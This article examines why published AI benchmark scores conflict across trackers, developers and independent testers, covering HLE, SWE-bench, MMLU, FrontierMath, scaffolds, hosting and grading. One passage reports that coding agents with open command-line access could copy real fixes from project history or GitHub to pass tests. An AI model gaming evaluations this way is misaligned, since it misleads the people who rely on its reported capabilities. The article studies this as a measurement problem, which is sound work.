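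The oldest score, 46.9%, belongs to Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic launched on 16 April. *Humanity's Last Exam*, from There's AI For That, lists the score under that date as self-reported and leaves the conditions blank, while Kami Labs specifies that the model had no tools. *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (Voss, 2026) dates the figure to April in the body, but the summary at the top omits the date and uses the present tense, so a seven-month-old score looks like the current record.

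It was not the highest score without tools even in April, because Mythos Preview had already reached 56.8%. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7* describes the new model as less broadly capable than Mythos Preview. The claim would be more defensible if Voss had limited it to models that were generally available. The choice of model affects the article's main argument, that human experts, at around 90%, still lead the best model without tools by more than 40 points. With Mythos Preview, the lead is about 33 points.

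The 65.0% comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which reports it as the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and gives 57.2% for OpenAI's own model. OpenAI explains in footnotes how it obtained some of the other Claude scores, but not this one. It probably came from Anthropic, although the published figures for the previous model, Claude Fable 5, differ slightly. OpenAI gives 63.8% with tools, while AI Stats gives 64.5% from Anthropic's launch table and notes that Anthropic had marked the row with a star.

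Like trackers, developers' launch tables often compile scores from several sources. Anthropic's table for Claude Opus 5.5 combined results from its own tests, scores from public leaderboards and a figure that OpenAI had reported for GPT-6 Astra. A tracker that copies such a table and labels every score "self-reported" would mislabel some of them.

Opus 4.7 scored 46.9% without tools and 54.7% with them, a difference of 7.8 points. Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% with tools, which is 18.1 points above Opus 4.7 without tools but only 10.3 points above Opus 4.7 with them. The 10.3 points combine real progress with any changes Anthropic made to its tools or token limits between the two tests.

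The 61.4% score is the hardest to place. Wikipedia's editors have kept separate tables for the full exam and the text-only questions, and one has sometimes been more out of date than the other. In a March 2026 copy of the article *Humanity's Last Exam*, the full-exam table used data from February 2026, but the text-only table dated from August 2025 and had a best score of 15.48%. Both tables credited Scale AI, one of the two organisations that created the exam. Comparing the March and September copies would show a rise of 46 points in six months, although the earlier score was already half a year old in March.

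The March heading also restricted the text-only table to models that cannot process images. If the September copy kept that restriction, 61.4% was the best score among those models only, and the table excluded models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra, which can process images. If the figure came from Artificial Analysis, which tests every model on the text questions, it must be from a later result than August's 55.5%. Without knowing the source and the setup, someone building a timeline cannot treat 61.4% as the record for the whole exam.

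Scores for a single model vary almost as much. The table lists four for Opus 4.7. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a later copy of the Wikipedia article, gives the one from Scale AI, and LayerLens' *Claude Opus 4.7 on Humanity's Last Exam* gives the lowest.

| Score | Tester | Known about the setup |
|---|---|---|
| 54.7% | Anthropic | With tools |
| 46.9% | Anthropic | Without tools |
| 36.2% | Scale AI | In the full-exam table, dated 1 May 2026 |
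| 30.8% | LayerLens | Ranked second of 97 models |

LayerLens ranks Opus 4.7 second with a score that would put it far down most other lists. A tracker that combined this score with a competitor's score from a launch post could easily rank the two models in the wrong order.

Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* attributes the confusion about the best result to leaderboards that exclude tools or mix full-exam scores with text-only scores. Trackers also disagree on how many questions the exam has. CodeSOTA's *Humanity's Last Exam* gives 3,000 and Stanford HAI gives 2,700, but the current version has 2,500. The higher numbers probably describe earlier versions.

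The exam's creators added another version on 22 September 2026, a refined subset of 1,000 questions called HLE-Diamond. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored 80.2% on it. A timeline maker who recorded that result under "Humanity's Last Exam" and treated 80% as saturation would declare the exam saturated in November 2026, even though the score covers fewer than half of its questions.

### The AI Index claim about SWE-bench Verified

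A similar process affected Stanford HAI's claim that performance on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 60% to "close to 100%" in a year. The claim most likely uses a scale relative to humans. The surrounding paragraph lists the benchmark among the tests on which models were still below the human baseline, and raw scores at the time were much lower than 100%. In February 2026, the best result with the common scaffold was 76.8%, for Claude 4.5 Opus, and Zero Shot Press gives a top score of 79.2% for the same month.

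A human baseline of about 80% would turn either score into something close to 100%, but it would not explain the 60% for 2024. Dividing both years' scores by the same baseline leaves their ratio unchanged, so for the chart to rise from 60% to nearly 100%, the 2024 score would have to be about three fifths of the 2025 score, or roughly 46% to 50%. But Business Data Solutions' *AI Benchmarks*, a wiki that summarises the reports, quotes 71.7% for 2024 from the previous year's edition, which would be about 90% on the chart with a baseline of 80%.

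The human scale therefore explains the high figure but not the size of the rise. Stanford HAI may have used a lower 2024 result than in its previous edition, perhaps because it changed its source or its way of dating models. Or it may have compared a raw score for 2024 with a relative one for 2025, which would exaggerate the improvement.

Some reports dropped the human baseline when they repeated the claim. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), the web page that presents the report, gives the rise as "from 60% to near 100% in a single year" without mentioning the baseline. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* repeats the claim in that form. Business Data Solutions concludes that the benchmark "has effectively saturated", a few lines below the 71.7%. AI Accelerator Institute's *The age of AI evangelism is over* is among the reports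 that kept the baseline, and describes the scores as nearly 100% "of the human baseline".

Raw scores later came much closer to the headline figure. By late November 2026, LMMarketCap listed a best result of 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified. A reader who checked the claim then would find a score that seemed to confirm it, and could wrongly date the benchmark's saturation to 2025, when the best published scores were only around 80%.

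## What developers report and how far independent tests agree

Many scores on trackers come from the companies that built the models. A company can make its model look strong without misstating any number, because it decides which benchmarks and competitors to show, how many attempts the model gets at each question, which questions count and which version of the model to test. Each decision can be reasonable, and the company may disclose them all, but trackers often list only the final score.

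The choice of benchmarks is the hardest to check. If a company tests its own model and an equally capable rival on 20 benchmarks, each model will lead on about ten by chance. If the company then publishes only the ten its own model won, every score will be correct, but its model will wrongly appear to be better. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* notes that even the leading developers share no common set of benchmarks and publish the ones that show their own models' strengths. It also found no GPQA Diamond scores for two Indian models, Param2 and Krutrim-2. Outsiders cannot tell whether the developers never ran the test or ran it and did not publish the results.

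Companies do sometimes publish unflattering results. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 with a table of benchmark scores, which the software developer Simon Willison transcribed in *Claude Opus 4.1*. The new model scored 56.0% on the airline part of TAU-bench, a test of customer-service agents, down from 59.6% for the previous version.

Selective reporting affects a saturation timeline most when a company stops publishing a score. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* recommended that developers report SWE-bench Pro, a related but separate test. A timeline built only from developer reports would get no more SWE-bench Verified scores from OpenAI after that, however well its models did. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), an independent testing company's leaderboard, supplied the missing scores for a while. On 1 September 2026 it listed Anthropic's Claude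 Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%, all with the same scaffold. Vals AI now considers the benchmark saturated and no longer runs it on new models. Almost three months after the September listing, LMMarketCap's best score was still two points below Vals AI's.

### Gemini Ultra and the human score on MMLU

In December 2023 Google presented Gemini Ultra as the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU. It scored 90.0%, compared with the 89.8% that the benchmark's creators had estimated for experts. The result depended on a method that used 32 attempts at each question. *Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report, calls this method "uncertainty-routed chain-of-thought".

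1. The model answers the question 32 times, writing out its reasoning each time.
2. If the share of attempts that agree on the most common answer is above a set threshold, that answer counts.
3. Otherwise, the method uses the model's "greedy" answer, which it produces by choosing the most likely next word at every point.

With a threshold of 60%, for example, an answer that came up in 24 of the 32 attempts would be accepted, but one that came up in only 14 would be replaced by the greedy answer. The researchers tuned the threshold for each model on a validation set, a group of questions separate from the final test. They also tried the same methods on OpenAI's GPT-4.

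| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy answer | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| Most common of 32 answers | 85.0% | about 87.3% |
| 32 answers with the threshold | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Gemini Ultra scored higher than GPT-4 only with the third method. Taking 32 answers added one point to Gemini Ultra's score, and the threshold added another five. GPT-4 gained about three points from the 32 answers and nothing more from the threshold. Google used the same methods for both models and published the lower scores as well, so readers could check the comparison.

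The choice of method also determined whether MMLU counted as saturated. With the third method, Gemini Ultra's 90.0% met both the human-parity rule and the 90% rule in December 2023. With one greedy answer per question, which is closer to how people use a chatbot, the model was about six points short of both. Even the 90.0% is weak evidence that Gemini Ultra outperformed experts, because it beat the human estimate by only 0.2 points. With about 14,000 questions in MMLU, the standard error of the score is slightly larger than that, at about 0.25 points.

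### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

A company may also test a model that differs from the one it later sells. OpenAI announced o3, a model designed to reason at length before answering, on 20 December 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* gives o3's score on FrontierMath as 25.2%. OpenAI released the model the following April. Epoch AI, which had created the benchmark, then tested it and measured about 10% (Dataconomy, 2025). Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, dates Epoch AI's results to 18 April 2025.

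OpenAI's and Epoch AI's tests differed in at least three ways, including how much computation the model used. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had said that the high score of 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", which means that the model did far more computation on each problem than usual. OpenAI had also published a lower score, which Epoch AI noted matched its own result, according to Dataconomy. People who remembered only the 25% were comparing Epoch AI's result with the higher of OpenAI's two scores.

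The problem set had also changed. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Epoch AI as saying that OpenAI's result may have come from an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch's test used 290. If the newer set contains all the earlier problems, this change cannot explain the whole gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems is about 29 correct answers, and even if all 29 were among the earlier 180, o3 would have scored only 16% on those.

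The third difference was the model. ARC Prize had tested a prerelease version of o3 on its own puzzles. ARC Prize said the public version was a different model, tuned for chat and product use, and that every released version used less computation than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou, an OpenAI employee, also said the company had optimized the production version for speed and real-world use. The published scores don't show how much of the gap came from the model and how much from the computation.

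OpenAI's role in the benchmark gave people another reason to doubt the 25%. Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned FrontierMath's 300 core problems. OpenAI owned them and could see the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set. Its involvement became public only on the day it announced o3's record. A company with access to the solutions could train on them, but the lower score in April is not evidence that OpenAI did so, because the other differences between the tests could explain it. Epoch AI remained free to publish its own results, and did so even though they were unfavourable to its funder.

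FrontierMath was far from saturated at either score, but anyone dating a milestone on it would face the same choice. The 25.2% is evidence of what OpenAI's internal version could do in December 2024, and the 10% is evidence of what the released model could do in April 2025. Attributing the first score to the released model would overstate its capability and date it too early.

### Missing problems on SWE-bench Verified

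Sometimes part of a benchmark won't run on a developer's computers. Epoch AI explains that OpenAI ran 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified for o3 and the smaller o4-mini because of infrastructure difficulties. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that OpenAI also used 477 problems for GPT-5, and that Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but all 500 for later models. The usual reasons for leaving problems out are technical, such as a test that needs internet access. Epoch AI itself runs 484 problems and expects its own omissions to have a negligible effect on the scores.

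Anthropic's launch post *Claude Opus 4.1* says that Anthropic tested its own Claude 4 models on all 500 problems, but that its scores for OpenAI's models cover only 477. Opus 4.1 scored 74.5%. A hypothetical competitor that scored 75.0% on the 477 problems would have solved 358 of them. On the full test, it would score 71.6% if it failed all 23 missing problems and 76.2% if it solved them all. Neither extreme is likely, but the competitor's half-point lead could easily disappear.

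The missing problems matter more as scores approach 100%. A model that solves 470 of the 500 problems scores 94.0%, but if all 23 omitted problems are among its 30 failures, it scores 98.5% on the rest. Problems that fail to run on one company's computers may also be harder for models to solve elsewhere, so this extreme case is more plausible than it would be if the omissions were random. The top score on Vals AI's leaderboard, 97.0%, corresponds to 15 failures out of 500, fewer than the 23 problems that OpenAI left out.

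### Where the competitors' scores come from

Launch reports usually compare the new model with others, and the developer can either test those models itself or copy their scores. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) checked which method developers used in 40 technical reports on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. He drew the reports at random from 64 that met his criteria. All 64 were published between 2020 and 2026 and linked from the documentation of a widely used software library.

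In 22 of the 40 reports, developers copied some or all of the scores for competing models from other reports. In 18 of these, they mixed copied scores with scores from their own runs. In eight reports, developers reran every competing model under one setup. For another 11, the coding is unclear on whether developers copied scores, so 22 may be an undercount.

Only eight reports included any evaluation by an outside party. Of these, only the Mistral 7B report also reran all the competing models, and its outside evaluation consisted of human judgements, so it did not confirm the benchmark scores. Because the count of eight includes any kind of outside evaluation, fewer reports may have had their benchmark results independently repeated.

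The exact counts are uncertain because language models classified the reports and no human has checked the results. Two models read every report and had to support each answer with a quotation, which a program then looked up in the text. A third model settled disagreements. The first two models agreed on 82% of reports when asked about copied scores, 85% when asked about reruns and 93% when asked about outside evaluation. A human reader might move several reports to a different category, but would probably still find that most developers had not rerun every competitor.

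The sample provides no direct evidence about closed models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Open-weight models should be easier to compare, since a developer can download a competitor's model and run it. As Türkoğlu points out, copying a score is sometimes the only option, and readers then need to know which scores the developer copied.

When a developer reruns a competitor's model under the same setup as its own, it still chooses that setup. Google tested GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra in the same ways, but the method behind Google's headline score added six points for Gemini Ultra and only about three for GPT-4. A copied score tends to favor the competitor instead, because it usually comes from the competitor's own report, which used settings chosen to suit the competitor's model.

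### Epoch AI's test of eight developers

The most direct evidence on developers' honesty is a comparison by Epoch AI. For each of eight companies, it took the best-performing model it had tested on GPQA Diamond and compared its own score with the one the company reported. In the table, the gap is the reported score minus Epoch AI's, z is the gap divided by the standard error, and p is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if only chance separated the scores. Scores are in percent, and all other values except z and p are in percentage points.

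| Model | Self-reported | Epoch AI | Standard error | Gap | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 | −0.06 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
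| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 | −1.00 | 0.32 |

No gap is close to statistically significant at the usual threshold of p = 0.05. Epoch AI concludes that most developers' scores agree closely with its own and that systematic exaggeration is rare. It also found no sign that developers had raised their GPQA scores by taking the majority answer from many attempts.

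Two of the "self-reported" scores need correcting. Mistral did not publish a GPQA result, so Epoch AI used one from an outside tester that Mistral had endorsed. That row therefore compares two independent tests and is not evidence about Mistral's own reporting.

Epoch AI's table lists 74.9% as Anthropic's score for Claude Opus 4.1, but Willison found 80.9% in Anthropic's launch table. Anthropic obtained the higher score with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers, in this case with up to 64,000 tokens. The 74.9% matches Claude Opus 4's score without extended thinking in Anthropic's *Claude 4*, the launch post for the previous generation. Epoch AI therefore seems to have paired its own test of Claude Opus 4.1 with Anthropic's published score for Claude Opus 4.

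If the table used 80.9% for Opus 4.1, the gap would be 7.7 points (z = 2.4, p ≈ 0.02), the only significant difference of the eight. This wouldn't show that Anthropic had exaggerated, because Epoch AI may have run the model without extended thinking, which raised the previous model's score by 4.7 points, from 74.9% to 79.6%.

### How much exaggeration the test could detect

A comparison can also miss a real difference because it is too imprecise. For a single model, the gap is significant only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is 3.9 points for Grok 4 and 6.3 points for DeepSeek R1. If a company overstated its score by three points and the standard error was 2.7, the test would detect the overstatement only about one time in five.

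Pooling the eight models gives a more sensitive test. The average gap is 0.7 points in the developers' favour. If the runs are independent, its standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, divided by eight:

√(2.2² + 3.2² + 3.2² + 2.8² + 2.0² + 2.6² + 2.7² + 2.7²) / 8 ≈ 0.96

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.2 to +2.5 points, so an average exaggeration of three points or more is unlikely, but one of a point or two would fit the data. Excluding the two doubtful rows raises the average gap to about 1.1 points, with an interval from −1.0 to +3.1. Five of the six remaining gaps favour the developer.

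The true uncertainty may be smaller than these intervals suggest, because developers and independent testers presumably used the same 198 questions. The gaps in the table are indeed smaller than expected from the errors, with a root mean square of about 1.7 points, compared with 2.7 for the errors.

The choice of models and benchmark also limits the conclusion. The table includes only one model per company, so it leaves out the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic scored ten points higher than Epoch AI did. It also excludes models that outsiders could not run, such as the early o3. GPQA Diamond is simple to administer because each item is a question with four answer choices. Epoch AI cautions that the findings may not apply to other benchmarks, and tests in which a model uses tools leave far more room for differences in setup.

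### How often published scores disagree

A much larger survey, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), is less reassuring. It gathered about 102,000 published results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of the 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark, 98.2% had scores from only one party, so readers have no other party's score to compare them with.

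That party is often an outside tester. Of the 213 results for GPT-5, only 27 came from OpenAI. Across the collection, the share of results reported only by the developer was highest, at 15.1%, for agentic benchmarks, in which a model carries out tasks with tools. It was 0.8% for safety benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the collection is incomplete, so some of the missing second scores may exist elsewhere. For example, they list FrontierMath as a benchmark for which only OpenAI had reported a GPT-5 score, although Epoch AI runs that test itself.

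Where several organisations had reported a score for the same model, benchmark and metric, the researchers compared the highest and lowest scores. They counted a divergence if the two differed by more than 5% of the metric's range, which is five points for a percentage score. Of the 181 groups of scores they compared, 94 (51.9%) diverged.

The paper also states that only 7.2% of the combinations scored by more than one party diverged, and describes the two figures as equivalent, but they have different denominators. There were about 900 such combinations, so about 65 diverged. The 94 diverging groups can fit into 65 combinations because one combination may have several metrics. But the 181 groups can cover at most 181 of the 900 combinations. The other 700 or more apparently had no pair of scores on the same metric that the researchers could compare, yet they are all counted as agreeing in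 the 7.2% figure.

The results for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, support this explanation. On that benchmark alone, 166 models had results from two or more organisations, nearly as many as the 181 groups in the whole collection, so most of the 166 must have lacked directly comparable scores. The 51.9% figure is the more relevant measure of how often comparable scores disagree, although it describes a small and unusual set of results.

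The five-point threshold does not account for sampling noise. On a test with 30 questions, two extra correct answers raise a score by 6.7 points, so chance alone can produce a divergence. On MMLU, a four-point gap represents more than 500 questions and almost certainly reflects a real difference between the tests, but it would not count as a divergence. Groups with many testers are also more likely to exceed the threshold, because the gap between the highest and lowest scores tends to widen as more scores are added.

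A divergence also does not mean that a developer overstated its result. GPT-5's scores on MATH-500 ranged from 84.7% on LLM Stats to 98.9% at Artificial Analysis. On MMLU-Pro, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2, while Arcadia Impact, another outside organisation, reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 models vary widely in size, so the two organisations may have tested different ones. Reuel and colleagues warn that their software can also confuse benchmarks with similar names, which would create false disagreements.

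The two studies are easier to reconcile than the headline figures suggest. None of the eight pairs in Epoch AI's table diverges under the five-point rule. Replacing the Opus 4.1 score with the 80.9% from Anthropic's launch table would create one divergence, even though both numbers could be correct for their setups. Epoch AI matched models and scores by hand and still made a mistake of this kind. Software that matches thousands of results is likely to make more, and the results usually omit the settings that would expose them.

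### When a developer's score can be trusted

A developer's score is most trustworthy when the test has a fixed set of questions and answers, the model has been released and outsiders can run it, and the report gives the number of attempts and the mode. Under roughly these conditions, Epoch AI's results differed from the developers' by less than three points, excluding the mismatched score for Opus 4.1. Even before anyone runs an outside test, a company that exaggerates a score under these conditions risks being found out within weeks.

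Scores from agentic benchmarks need more caution because a company can fit the scaffold and the instructions to its own model. For TAU-bench, Anthropic disclosed that it had added advice on reasoning to the prompt and raised the maximum number of steps from 30 to 100. The resulting score fairly measures what the model can do with that help, but it is a poor basis for comparison with a model that got the standard prompt and 30 steps.

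A score for an unreleased model is evidence only of what the company achieved internally, since nobody else can repeat the test. Scores for competitors in a launch table are weaker evidence than the developer's scores for its own model, because the developer may have copied them or tested the competitors under conditions that suited them badly. The competitor's own report or an independent test is a safer source.

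The closer a score is to the saturation threshold, the more accurate it needs to be. If the threshold is 90% and a company reports 96% on a simple test, a three-point error doesn't change the crossing date. A report of 91% needs confirmation, because scores commonly differ by two points even when everyone tests honestly. In the invented accounting test, a difference of that size moved the saturation date by five months.

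## Why one model gets different scores on one benchmark

A benchmark usually fixes only the tasks and the correct answers, so each tester chooses the rest of the setup. Some of these choices move a score by a fraction of a point, others by more than 80 points.

### Prompt and sampling settings

On a multiple-choice test such as GPQA Diamond, the main choices are the wording of the prompt and the temperature. Epoch AI found four different prompts and three default temperatures, from 0 to 1, in four testing libraries. It then ran gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, under several combinations, and the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%.

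Chance could explain the six-point gap, although a gap that size between two rival models would be large. On 198 questions, a score of 77% from a single run has a standard error of about 3 points, and Epoch AI saw similar variation when it kept the implementation the same. The prompt may still affect scores, because a real effect of two points would be too small to detect with this much noise.

Older models could be far more sensitive to the choice of harness. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites two MMLU scores for Meta's LLaMA 65B, 63.7% and 48.8%, from different harnesses. The difference is about 2,000 questions, far too many to be due to chance.

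Small and specialised models still have this problem. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models, four of them built for security work. The prompt for one benchmark, CyberMetric, contained a placeholder to show where the answer should go. Four models misread it. Two returned mostly empty answers, one copied the placeholder, and one carried on writing the instructions. All four gave valid answers once the researchers removed the placeholder.

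CyberMetric's paper describes random sampling at a temperature of 1, but the script released with it always picks the most likely next word. For Primus-Merged, a small security model, the two settings gave scores 40 points apart. Of the 500 questions, 274 changed between right and wrong. Since the net change was 200, about 237 changed in one direction and 37 in the other, so the score gap understates how many answers changed. Berriche and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to whether the model followed the required answer format, and much less to what it knew.

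### The scaffold

On agentic benchmarks, the scaffold matters more than the prompt because it determines which tools the model has and what information the model receives after each step. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold moved SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit research organisation, found similar effects on SWE-bench Pro. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares Terminus-2, a plain scaffold that gives every model only a command line, with Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. The last column gives the developers' published scores, and all values are percentages.

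| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Developer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 54.7 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3 | 50.7 | 54.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4 | 52.1 | 52.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7 | not tested | 53.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4 | not tested | 51.6 |

Codex added about 4 points for the largest OpenAI model and about 15 for the smallest, which fits Epoch AI's observation that weaker models depend more on their scaffold. But Claude Opus 4.6 scored 3.3 points higher in the plain scaffold than in Anthropic's report, so a developer's own setup is not always better.

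Adding a fixed number of points can't correct for a scaffold, because its effect varies between models. On CORE-Bench Hard, another agentic test, Batzner and colleagues found that switching to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, substantially raised accuracy for one of two Claude Opus models and lowered it for the other. R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026) gives two sets of scores for Claude models on a test of command-line jobs, one from OpenAI's report and one from Anthropic's harness. Claude Mythos 5 scored 84.3% in OpenAI's report and 88.0% in Anthropic's harness, a difference of 3.7 points. Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights, scored only 0.9 points higher in Anthropic's harness. Something other than the weights must explain the smaller gain, perhaps Fable 5's safeguards or chance.

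Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, computing environment and token limits for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, then reran the most important models and found significantly higher scores. Because all three changed at once, nobody can tell how much each contributed. Epoch AI's scores were still lower than OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.1* lists 68% for that model and its *GPT-5.2* lists 74% for the successor, while OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* lists 76.3% and 80.0%.

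The 16 problems that Epoch AI leaves out cannot account for the whole gap. If GPT-5.1 had solved all of them, its score would have risen only to about 69%. The rest of the gap probably comes from the scaffold, the prompt or the model's reasoning settings. Both organisations found that GPT-5.2 scored higher than GPT-5.1, but a tracker that combined OpenAI's score for GPT-5.1 with Epoch AI's score for GPT-5.2 would show a decline of 2.3 points.

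### The computer the model works on

When a model writes and runs programs, testers can limit the available memory and processing power in different ways. Anthropic noticed that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic had used that amount as a hard limit, so its system shut down any task that exceeded it even for a moment, while the official leaderboard's host tolerates brief overruns.

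For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran one Claude model under six resource limits, with the same harness and tasks each time. When the recommended amount was a hard limit, infrastructure errors caused 5.8% of tasks to fail. Tripling the limit cut that rate to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway.

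Above three times the recommended amount, the extra resources began to help the model solve tasks. Between that level and no limit, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4, so fewer crashes can explain less than half of the gain. Some models start a statistics task by installing many standard packages, which works only with plenty of memory. Others write the code for the calculations themselves and need much less. A tight limit therefore favours models that need little memory, while a generous one helps those that use heavy tools.

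Differences in computing resources changed scores by a total of 6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need fewer resources. Five times the memory added 1.54 points across 227 problems, with ten attempts at each. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leads below 3 points on agentic coding tests unless the setups are documented and match.

The environment can also make a test too easy. CAIS found that agents with unrestricted command-line access could look up the real fix in a project's stored history or on GitHub. It hid the history and blocked GitHub before its runs, and Epoch AI takes similar precautions. A tester who takes neither precaution may record a higher score because the model copied the answer.

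### Marking the answers

Berriche and colleagues rescored the same model answers under different rules, so only the rules could change the score. Primus-Merged scored 0.3% on one benchmark when its whole answer had to match the key, and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match. On another task, the released script ignored every answer it could not parse. It parsed only two of the 1,000 answers from Google's Gemma-4, and both were correct, so the model scored 100%. Counting the other 998 answers as wrong gives 0.2%.

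The scoring method can also reverse a ranking. Some testers take the answer from the text a model writes, while others compare the probabilities it assigns to each option, and neither method is clearly wrong. On one security benchmark, Gemma-4 scored 45.7% with the first method and 86.6% with the second, while Alibaba's Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% and 59.2%. Qwen3.6 therefore leads by about 40 points with the first method and trails by about 27 with the second.

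These are extreme cases. The median effect was 1.3 points across the eight models affected by differences in how scripts extract answers. Extreme errors are also the easiest to catch, because a tester who sees a capable model score 0.3% will look for a fault, while a score that is off by three points looks ordinary.

Some benchmarks use a second language model to grade answers or to play the customer that an agent serves, and Epoch AI notes that the choice of this second model can have a sizable effect on scores. Programming benchmarks avoid this by running tests on the code, but passing the tests is a narrow standard. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR paid four maintainers of three software projects to review patches that SWE-bench's automatic grader had accepted. The maintainers would have rejected many of them, so the same models would score lower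 if maintainers did the grading.

### The service that hosts the model

The same open-weight model can score differently depending on which company hosts it. Epoch AI ran five open models on GPQA Diamond through different API providers, keeping everything else constant, and every model's score varied by provider. Some providers refused requests when traffic was heavy, returned empty answers, or cut answers off before the advertised length. Amazon's service did not receive the reasoning setting for gpt-oss, so the model performed the same at all three reasoning levels.

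The losses were worst for newer models. Providers served the recent GLM-4.6 noticeably less well than the established Qwen3, and bugs of this kind tend to disappear in the weeks after a release. Independent testers want to publish results as soon as a model comes out, so a low first score may rise later even though the model has not changed. Epoch AI's experiment somewhat overstates the effect on its published results, because it counted an answer as wrong if the service still failed after three retries, while Epoch AI normally retries until no errors remain.

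The format in which software exchanges messages with the model also affects scores. Most providers accept a standard format called Chat Completions, so the same code can test many models. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified with its newer Responses format. Epoch AI also cites a 23-point difference on TAU-bench that the Chinese developer MiniMax found between its own interface and Chat Completions. The likely reason is that Chat Completions can drop the model's earlier reasoning between steps, but Epoch AI does not explain the difference, and MiniMax was testing its own product.

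### Limits on tokens and time

A limit on answer length that is too low can prevent a model from answering at all. Berriche and colleagues found that the SecEval benchmark limited answers to five tokens, while the service hosting GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16. Every request failed, and the script graded the error messages as answers. GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% because some of those messages happened to contain the right letter. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

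Another benchmark's settings ended each response at the first line break. Qwen3.6 produces a line break while it is still reasoning, so it never reached an answer. Giving it enough tokens and letting it finish raised its score by 85.9 points.

Models that reason at length need much higher token limits. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss needed over 32,000 tokens per question to be tested properly on GPQA Diamond, and it excluded providers with lower limits. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI allows 2 million tokens per problem, not counting text that the system can reuse from earlier steps. It says models reach this limit only when something goes wrong, such as an endless loop, so a higher limit would hardly change those scores.

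Under a time limit, how much work a model can do depends on the speed of the hardware and the provider. CAIS gives an agent 100 minutes per task, and a slow connection uses up some of that time. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because of traffic on its servers, though it has not measured the effect.

### When someone repeats the test

Faults at any of these steps can prevent researchers from reproducing a score. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from Stanford's HELM project and compared each answer's score with the official record. They couldn't make the comparison for one benchmark because the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows, so the same HELM recipe selected different examples. On a reasoning test, the official record contained only empty answers from the model Pythia, all marked zero, while the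 rerun produced real answers and a low score above zero. On WikiFact, a test of factual recall, about 92% of the individual scores agreed, and random sampling could explain the differences in the rest.

The researchers could trace these causes because HELM publishes individual answers. The hosting platform is missing or marked as unknown for 98% of the more than 200,000 results in their own collection.

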